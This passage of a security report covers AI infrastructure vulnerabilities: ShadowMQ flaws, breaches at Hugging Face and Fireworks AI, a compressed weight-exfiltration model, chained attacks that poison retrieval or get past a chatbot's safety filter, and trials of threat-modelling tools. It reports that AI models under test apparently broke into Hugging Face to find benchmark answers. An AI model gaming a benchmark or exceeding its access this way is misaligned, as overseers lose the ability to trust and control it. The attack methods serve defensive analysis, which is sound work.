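In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, and rebuilt program objects from their contents. This weakness, the same type as in the first DALI flaw, let an attacker run code. The researchers then found nearly identical code in other inference software. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and SGLang's developers noted in a comment that one of their files came from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

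| Project | CVE | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta had replaced the unsafe message format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A safe engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA had added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular had replaced the unsafe message format |
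| SGLang | None listed | Developers had made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Still vulnerable |

A company using SGLang would have found no match in the CVE records for Llama Stack and vLLM. The InfraScope search system addresses this problem.

The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the original flaw, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical). If an organization fixes critical flaws within days and medium ones within months, the score it uses would determine how long the server stayed open to attack.

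Oligo Security demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. It also found thousands of internet-exposed connections that use the same messaging system, some clearly on production inference servers. Not all of these are vulnerable, because the messaging system is common and can be safe. Oligo lists theft of model data as a possible result but does not describe any attacker who achieved it.

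### Intruders who reached datasets and weights

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an intrusion in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets. The intruder ran code on a processing machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, gaining access to some internal datasets.

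The intruder was a system of AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to models it was testing. According to Fortune (2026), the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the ExploitGym benchmark.

The datasets were therefore the target, unlike in the mining campaigns. In an asset-level analysis, the intruder could inspect a dataset, and the answers in it could have been used to falsify a validation result. The attack was still not specific to AI, because the malicious dataset attacked the ordinary software that opened it rather than poisoning a model.

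Three months later, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) gives the fullest account, summarising the company's bulletin of 9 November. On 6 October the company discovered that intruders had used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs. On 23 and 24 October, they got into Fireworks' development machines through an attack on an outside cloud provider and ran an unauthorised job. The data they accessed included dataset fragments and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

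The intruders probably wanted computing they could sell, as with Ray, rather than the model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Investigators at Google have seen such charges exceed $100,000 in a day at other companies, and reach $1 million in total at some.

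The hack affected Fireworks' customers in different ways. Arghire (2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*) reports that the intruders accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Fireworks had said it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs from its inference service. Both statements may be true, because Notion also used Fireworks to classify its customers' AI conversations.

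The intrusion at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, led back to ordinary software. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records of what coding agents had done. Some records contained working credentials, which led to a tampered version of a coding extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. The intruders did not need to trick a model at any point. An analyst who treated the records as model outputs that could only reveal what users had typed would have missed this route.

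### From reading weights to stealing them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The Fireworks breach is probably the closest case since then. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data. But the weights accessed were unfinished and belonged to a few of Fireworks' customers, so the breach does not show that anyone took a complete, working model or that a leading AI company has lost the weights of its main model.

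An attacker who can read weights on a server still has to get them out. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each fills two terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long this would take against a careful defender. It assumes the attacker controls the inference server and can read unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a disk. It also assumes the outgoing connection has only enough bandwidth for normal traffic and the defender inspects everything that leaves. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking replies to accounts they control.

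The time in days, T, and the chance of finishing before the defender notices, P, are

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

P = (1 − p)^T

The model has size M, and compression makes it c times smaller. Each of N accounts receives an amount E of data per day, and a fraction s of it can carry hidden data. The defender has a probability p of detecting the attack on any given day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts each receive 20 MB a day in text, images and speech, and that a tenth of this can carry hidden data. The attacker can extract 20 GB a day, so stealing a two-terabyte model takes 100 days. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Compressing the model 16-fold shortens the theft to just over six days and raises the chance of success to 94%.

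Companies already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a stolen model further because the copy only has to work after the thief restores it with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they reduced to 1.15 bits per weight. They then restored it by training it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

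The evidence for the paper's upper figure, 100-fold compression, is weaker. Part of it comes from a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but close weights do not guarantee equally good answers. A 7-billion-weight model compressed to 1.52 bits per weight scored 48.5% on MMLU, well above the 34% from an existing compression method, but it had much less restorative training than the smaller model. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress. If so, a defender who relies on file size has less time than the uncompressed figure suggests, perhaps days instead of months.

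Many companies lack even that protection. At one gigabit per second, the 240 GB archive in the Ray case would take 32 minutes to download. The paper's calculation applies to a provider that limits and inspects its outgoing traffic, and operators who had left Ray open to the internet were probably doing neither. Smaller models are also much easier to steal, with or without compression.

Limiting outgoing traffic makes the theft take longer, and halving the amount available for hidden data doubles the time. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or find, but they favour forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that let an owner identify a stolen copy. These watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust, but they do not prevent theft.

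### Whether ordinary patching is enough

Updating Triton removes the whole chain, whether the attacker wanted to steal a model, change its answers or mine cryptocurrency, so a security engineer might reasonably ask why any of this analysis is necessary. Considerable evidence supports this objection. The known intruders mostly wanted computing power and credentials, as they would on any other server, and Wiz concludes from its own work that "old-school" infrastructure flaws are the immediate threat to AI systems. A small company that can update all its servers overnight should do that before drawing up a footprint.

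Larger companies have to decide which machines to update first, and many teams start with those open to the internet. This can put AI systems in the wrong order. For the container escape, Wiz says internet exposure is irrelevant and hosts running containers from untrusted or public sources should come first. Those hosts could include a training cluster deep inside a company's network.

An engineer could follow that advice without knowing anything about attacks on AI. The AI assets matter when two hosts are equally exposed. If one runs a model that anyone can download and the other trains a private model on patients' records, the second should usually come first.

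Patching also fails where no patch exists or where nobody knows a vulnerable program is running. The remedy for the Ray flaw is to keep the job interface off untrusted networks and put an access check in front of it. A scanner that compares version numbers may not help. *Securing the AI Agent* says that many scanners have no entries for new AI software, and that some projects use build numbers or development labels that ordinary version comparisons misread. The paper comes from researchers at the Chinese company Tencent who built their own scanner, so they have an interest in finding others inadequate, but the Ray case supports their criticism.

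What to monitor also depends on the possible consequences for the AI system. Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power, though the Ray intruders limited how much they used. Weight theft should appear as unusual outgoing traffic, and poisoning as changes to data that nobody on the team made. Someone who watches only GPU load could miss both the theft and the poisoning.

The patching objection is weakest after an intrusion, because an update closes the way in without undoing what the intruder did.

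| What the intruder could do | What may remain after the update | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | A copy outside the company | Search records of outgoing traffic, and check suspicious models for a watermark |
| Change the weights of a running model | Altered weights until the model reloads | Reload the weights from a trusted copy |
| Change stored weights | An altered model | Compare with a trusted copy and restore it |
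| Contribute to training data | A backdoor in any model trained on the data | Check the data, then return to an earlier model or retrain |
| Take a token for publishing models | Access to the published models | Cancel the token and check the models |

Hugging Face did much of this in July. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also checked its public models and datasets, found no evidence of tampering, and verified that its published software was clean. It had more than 17,000 recorded events it could use to reconstruct what the intruder had touched.

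A company without such records, or without trusted copies of its data, has to weigh the time and expense of retraining against the chance of a backdoor, unless it can show that the intruder never had write access to the training data or the model. Retraining the advertising classifier from the earlier example might take a few days, while retraining a large language model could cost millions of dollars.

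Finding a mining program on a cluster doesn't rule out tampering with the AI system. Some Ray clusters were open for months, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found several criminal groups on the same machines, shutting down each other's miners. Any of these groups could have changed a training set during that time, as could an intruder who left no miner.

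## Tests of the analysis methods: chained attacks, case studies and user trials

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether asset-level analysis, or any rival method, finds links between ordinary vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems that a company's own engineers would miss. A company with a newly reported driver flaw and a private model to protect would want to know this. Researchers have assembled chains of attacks, worked through example systems and had people try out threat-modelling tools. These studies provide some evidence of how usable the methods are and how much they cover.

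### Chains built from known attacks

Researchers who devise attacks on models often assume that the attacker already knows or controls something. In a 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues argue that an attacker can gain that knowledge or control through a conventional flaw. For example, knowing a model's architecture makes it easier to copy the model by querying it, and researchers had already inferred architectures from hardware leaks. An attacker who combines the two methods can start without knowing the architecture or the weights.

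The survey assembles four combinations of this kind from published work and discusses four more without experiments. It also calls for severity scores that reflect how sensitive the asset is and how much access the attacker needs. A few flipped bits may have no effect on a model with billions of weights, but they can do great damage if the attacker knows which bits to flip.

In 2026 several of the same researchers presented *Cascade*, a framework that searches for such combinations. Their co-authors included Jose Rodrigo Sanchez Vicarte, first author of the Intel paper on asset-level analysis. The team collected 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 CVEs in AI software and a set of hardware attacks. The user describes the AI system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's level of access. A language model proposes combinations, the framework tries them, and the model revises them after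 each failure until one works or time runs out. This is still top-down analysis, because it begins with the attacker's goal, but software does the repetitive part.

One chained attack in the paper combines a database flaw with poisoned retrieval. A retrieval system looks up documents in a database and adds them to the user's prompt before the model answers. If an attacker plants false documents in the database, the model may repeat them as fact. Planting them normally requires privileged access to the database or control of a public source that feeds it. CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in the LangChain library, can remove that requirement because it lets an ordinary user's prompt tamper with the database.

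At the level of assets, the attacker initially controls only their own prompts. The flaw lets them contribute to the retrieval dataset and, through it, to other people's prompts, which gives them influence over the answers those people receive. A defender can break this chain by fixing the library or by giving the program that looks up documents read-only access to the database. The paper reports no success rate for the chain.

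Another combination starts with an attacker who can attach a device to the data connections inside a server. These connections may carry a model's confidence scores even if the service never shows them to users. The attacker can read the scores and use them to work out whether particular examples were in the training data (membership inference). The paper adds that this attacker no longer has to train imitations of the model, a usual step in membership inference. That may be optimistic, because the imitations help an attacker learn which scores indicate a training example, and an attacker with the raw scores still has to learn this. The attack also requires physical access and readable traffic, so a defender can block it by guarding the server or encrypting the connection.

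Both links are plausible, and an analyst who looked at either conventional weakness alone could easily overlook them. But the database example is poor evidence that Cascade finds what people miss, because the 2024 survey had already paired a LangChain database injection with poisoned retrieval. The paper also does not report how many combinations the search tried, how many looked promising but failed, or what a security team would have found in the same system.

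### The success rates in Cascade

The paper's main demonstration combines software, hardware and model weaknesses to get a harmful request past a chatbot's safety filter. Its overall success rates range from 57% to 77%, depending on the variant. The researchers calculated these rates as

P(success) = P(bit flips) × P(filter passes the request) × P(model answers it)

For the most successful variant, the product is 0.993 × 0.94 × 0.82, or about 0.77. They measured the second and third probabilities themselves. They took the figures for the first, 97.3% and 99.3%, from two earlier papers on Rowhammer. The fault-injection tool they cite changes values in a running model through software, and they report no bit flips of their own in real memory.

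Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Independence is doubtful for the filter and the model, because a request that is difficult at one step may also be difficult at the other. The researchers tested the filter on 50 requests and report 41 successes against the model, which is 82% of 50. If they used the same 50 requests both times, the number of successes at each step determines the minimum and maximum number of requests that could have succeeded at both.

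| Filter passes | Model answers | Both, if independent | Both, lowest possible | Both, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 82% | 59% | 54% | 72% |
| 82% | 82% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
| 94% | 82% | 77% | 76% | 82% |

The lowest value assumes that no request fails at both steps, and the highest assumes that the failures overlap as much as possible. Assuming independence hardly affects the estimate for the most successful variant, but the true figure for the least successful could be up to 13 points higher or 5 points lower.

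The bit-flip rate is a bigger problem, because a rate measured on another team's memory chips may not hold on the machine that runs the filter. In the Toronto group's tests, two GPUs with the same type of memory and the same processor design behaved completely differently. The paper also gives no success rate for the opening step of the attack, and it assumes the attacker's program already shares a physical machine with the filter. If the opening step worked half the time and the attacker got onto the right machine half the time, 77% would fall to 19%. The steps could also interfere with each other, for example if the operator's software responded to the first step by moving programs to other machines. The experiments make the chain credible, but its success rate is unknown.

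### The Intel method's own examples

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply asset-level analysis to two systems. One is Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for answering questions from a company's documents. They list seven assets, including the source documents, users' queries and the vector database, which stores text as numbers so that a program can search it by meaning. An attacker might be able to read this database, alter it or only add to it. They then consider a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to ignore its safety rules. They conclude that carefully written prompts might get past the safety filter, and that the defender should concentrate on this risk.

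This is sound advice, but many engineers would have given it without the method. The weaknesses in the example are hypothetical, such as tampering with requests "if authentication is bypassed", and none has a CVE number. The example also departs from the method's vocabulary. It treats the filter as an asset, although filters are not among the eight asset types, and its summary table mostly uses "read", "write" and "execute" instead of the nine capabilities. Someone would have to relabel everything before a program could match it with a list of attack requirements.

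The other system is an AI agent that writes, compiles and debugs programs in Rust. The main threat is dependency confusion, in which a build tool downloads an attacker's public package because it has the same name as a company's private one. According to the paper, the attacker needs some control over the project's list of packages, a build that uses the list, influence over the code the model writes, and knowledge of how the company names its private packages. The company can defend itself by making the build tool always use the private source and having a person approve changes to the list. The paper also outlines an attack in which the agent's debugging tools expose secrets in memory.

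In the Rust example, the attacker uses an AI agent to reach ordinary software. A defender with a driver flaw has to work out the reverse, whether a flaw in ordinary software lets an attacker reach an AI system. Neither example covers a hardware flaw, although the paper uses hardware faults to explain why specialists need a common vocabulary. That passage describes in a few sentences how a fault could temporarily change a model's weights and lead to an evasion attack, but it doesn't name a device or its settings.

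Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say their approach can reveal vulnerabilities that "might be missed through traditional security analysis". They did not compare it with a traditional analysis of the same two systems, so the examples cannot show whether this is true. Another team could use their software to make the comparison, but the paper contains no link to the analysis engine and no measurements of its accuracy or speed. The knowledge base of attacks was unfinished, and the paper details the requirements for only a few attacks.

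### Seven people try ThreatFinderAI

A user trial is better evidence than a worked example because someone other than the method's inventor does the analysis. In 2024 von der Assen and colleagues ran one for ThreatFinderAI, their tool for asset-centric threat modelling. The user diagrams an AI system using a library that includes 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool then looks up threats to those assets in ATLAS and in catalogues from ENISA and OWASP.

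Four experts, two in cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science, first analysed a healthcare platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They worked without ThreatFinderAI and listed 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then received a description of the platform and a video tutorial, and analysed the platform with ThreatFinderAI. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat. These were the group's two data scientists, a software graduate and, more surprisingly, a pharmacist who had trouble identifying the assets. The participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62.

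The pharmacist's success may owe more to the tool's catalogue than to anyone's analysis. ThreatFinderAI held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. A participant who accepted all 96 would have found every threat on that list, plus 52 that were not on it. The paper acknowledges that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but it does not report how many they kept. Apart from the experts, no one analysed the platform without the tool for comparison. The paper's summary says that participants "effectively identified all potential threats", but that describes only four of the seven.

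The paper also describes a law firm that considered using a language model to draft objection letters. A cloud architect drew a diagram of the system, and ThreatFinderAI listed six possible threats to the confidentiality of customer data. Three remained after the team excluded those that arise while the model is being developed. Customer details could leak through the prompt, sensitive text could appear in the output, or someone could steal records from the firm's existing cloud database. The team set the database threat aside because the firm already knew about it.

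That was sensible for a firm deciding whether to add a language model, but it removed the only threat that involved the firm's existing software. The case study therefore could not show whether an attacker could reach the model through a flaw in the database.

ThreatFinderAI also uses experts' estimates to calculate financial risk. Experts estimated that leaks would drive customers away between zero and five times in ten years, costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool's simulation gave a middle value of about 1.8 million francs. Multiplying the midpoints of the estimates gives only 750,000, so a firm should check such a result before using it to rank threats.

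### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied ThreatFinderAI, which a different team had developed earlier, and two other methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to this system. ThreatFinderAI covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of computing resources. One of the other methods covered the same four, and the third covered all of these four except prompt injection.

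None of the methods covered supply-chain weaknesses, the category that would normally include a flawed library or container. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that the methods had no explicit way to represent such components. The trial also looked only at the parts of the system that use a language model and the data passing in and out of them. It would have missed a flaw elsewhere in the system, even one that let an attacker change that data.

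Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the findings. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven measures, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings reflect how useful the output looked to them and give little evidence of whether they could have produced it.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, came closer to a fair test. They used a cloud application and an imitation bank with an AI customer-support service, both of which programmers had deliberately filled with flaws for security practice. The researchers gave the threat-modelling tools diagrams and descriptions but withheld the list of known flaws until scoring. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5 and catalogues such as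 ATLAS, with Microsoft's long-established Threat Modeling Tool.

| Known flaws | Found by ThreMoLIA | Found by Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in the cloud application | 7 | 4 |
| 53 ordinary flaws in the bank | 48 | 35 |
| 10 AI flaws in the bank | 10 | 0 |
| All 70 | 65 | 39 |

Microsoft's tool missed every AI flaw, which is unsurprising because it is built around STRIDE. ThreMoLIA also did better on ordinary flaws, but its result for the bank application combines two configurations that separately found 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws. The researchers renamed both applications because they may have been in GPT-5's training data, although a model might still recognise a familiar design.

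The scores also don't measure false alarms, so a tool can raise its coverage simply by listing more threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, since there is no limit to the threats one could reasonably imagine. This makes sense for a team still designing a product, but a company deciding which servers to update tonight has to spend time on every wrong lead.

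The main limitation of this test for studying links between flaws is that the researchers scored each flaw separately. A tool that listed both a database injection and a chatbot that repeats planted text would get two points, whether or not it reported that one could lead to the other. *Cascade*'s database chain would therefore earn no extra points. Scanners that cover several layers can also miss these links. AI-Infra-Guard, the scanner in *Securing the AI Agent*, has more than 1,400 rules for known vulnerabilities and a separate set of jailbreak tests. A company could learn from it that a server is vulnerable and that a model is easy to jailbreak, but still have to work out whether the first problem makes the second worse.

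*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) counted false alarms by checking participants' threats for a home-monitoring system against an agreed list, but deliberately did not count the threats they had missed. False alarms may matter more now that language models help with threat analysis. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot with 41 participants, in which the groups that had a language model's help in judging whether threats were real produced more false alarms.

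In *Auspex* (2025), specialists rated threat models that a language model had generated, and mostly agreed that the scenarios were realistic. Such ratings don't reveal threats that the model missed. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, which makes it possible to identify omissions. The three language models in that study suggested some plausible threats that were not among the 745, but their analyses were shallower and less reliable than experts' threat models.

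### A fair test

A fair test would need a system containing attack chains that someone has already run end to end in a laboratory. The analysts would receive the system's design, settings and list of known flaws, but not the chains. Some flaws should enable an AI-specific attack, and others should appear to but lack one necessary condition. Without these near misses, an analyst who called every flaw dangerous would get full marks. The flaw in the advertising company's augmentation library could supply both cases, because it allows a backdoor in training but not in read-only validation.

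*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how language models change penetration testing, offers a good model for comparing the analysts. It paired 40 participants mainly by experience and randomly assigned the members of each pair to different conditions. Participants had eight hours to test the same environment. A test of asset-level analysis could use the same design, giving one member of each pair the Intel method and the other CVE records and ATLAS. With 20 pairs and no ties, the analysts using the Intel method would have to do better in at least 15 pairs for the result to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance.

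The attack-graph approach of Bitton and colleagues is also an obvious candidate for comparison, because it automatically finds attack paths of several steps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) labels each vulnerability with the life-cycle phase where it first appears, the software layer it abuses and the part of the system it compromises. A trial could show whether those labels are enough or whether analysts also need to know what an attacker can read or change.

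For every link, the analyst would name the flaw, the asset it reaches, the capability it gives and the attack it enables. If H is the number of real links found, M the number missed and F the number of false alarms, the two scores are

share of real links found = H / (H + M)

share of reported links that are real = H / (H + F)

Suppose the system contains 20 real links. One analyst reports 200 links, of which 18 are real, and so finds 90% of the real links, but only 9% of the report is correct. Another reports 20 links, of which 14 are real, and scores 70% on both measures. A company whose survival depends on one secret model might prefer the first analyst, but checking the 182 false leads at an hour each would take one person more than four weeks.

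The scorers would have to count each link between a flaw and an attack only once. Otherwise, a single backdoor that many combinations of flaws could support would dominate the results. They should also check any reported link that is missing from the answer key, without knowing which analyst reported it, because the system's builders may have overlooked a real link.

Public practice applications are risky test cases because people and language models may already know their flaws. New attack chains kept secret until the test is over would be safer, and people with no stake in any of the methods should build and score them. Most of the work so far lacks this independence. Cascade, the Intel method, ThreatFinderAI and ThreMoLIA were all tested or illustrated by their own developers.

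Attacks that start from hardware flaws would be the hardest to test, because few people can run such a chain on a real GPU. The organisers could instead test the analysis in two parts. They could give AI specialists a verified description of a fault, such as "temporary, limited changes to weights during inference, with ECC off", and see which attacks the specialists connect it to. They could also give several hardware specialists the same fault report and compare what each says it would let an attacker do. If one writes "limited changes to weights" and another "arbitrary changes to everything in GPU memory", AI specialists working from those descriptions will reach different conclusions, however well they do their own part.
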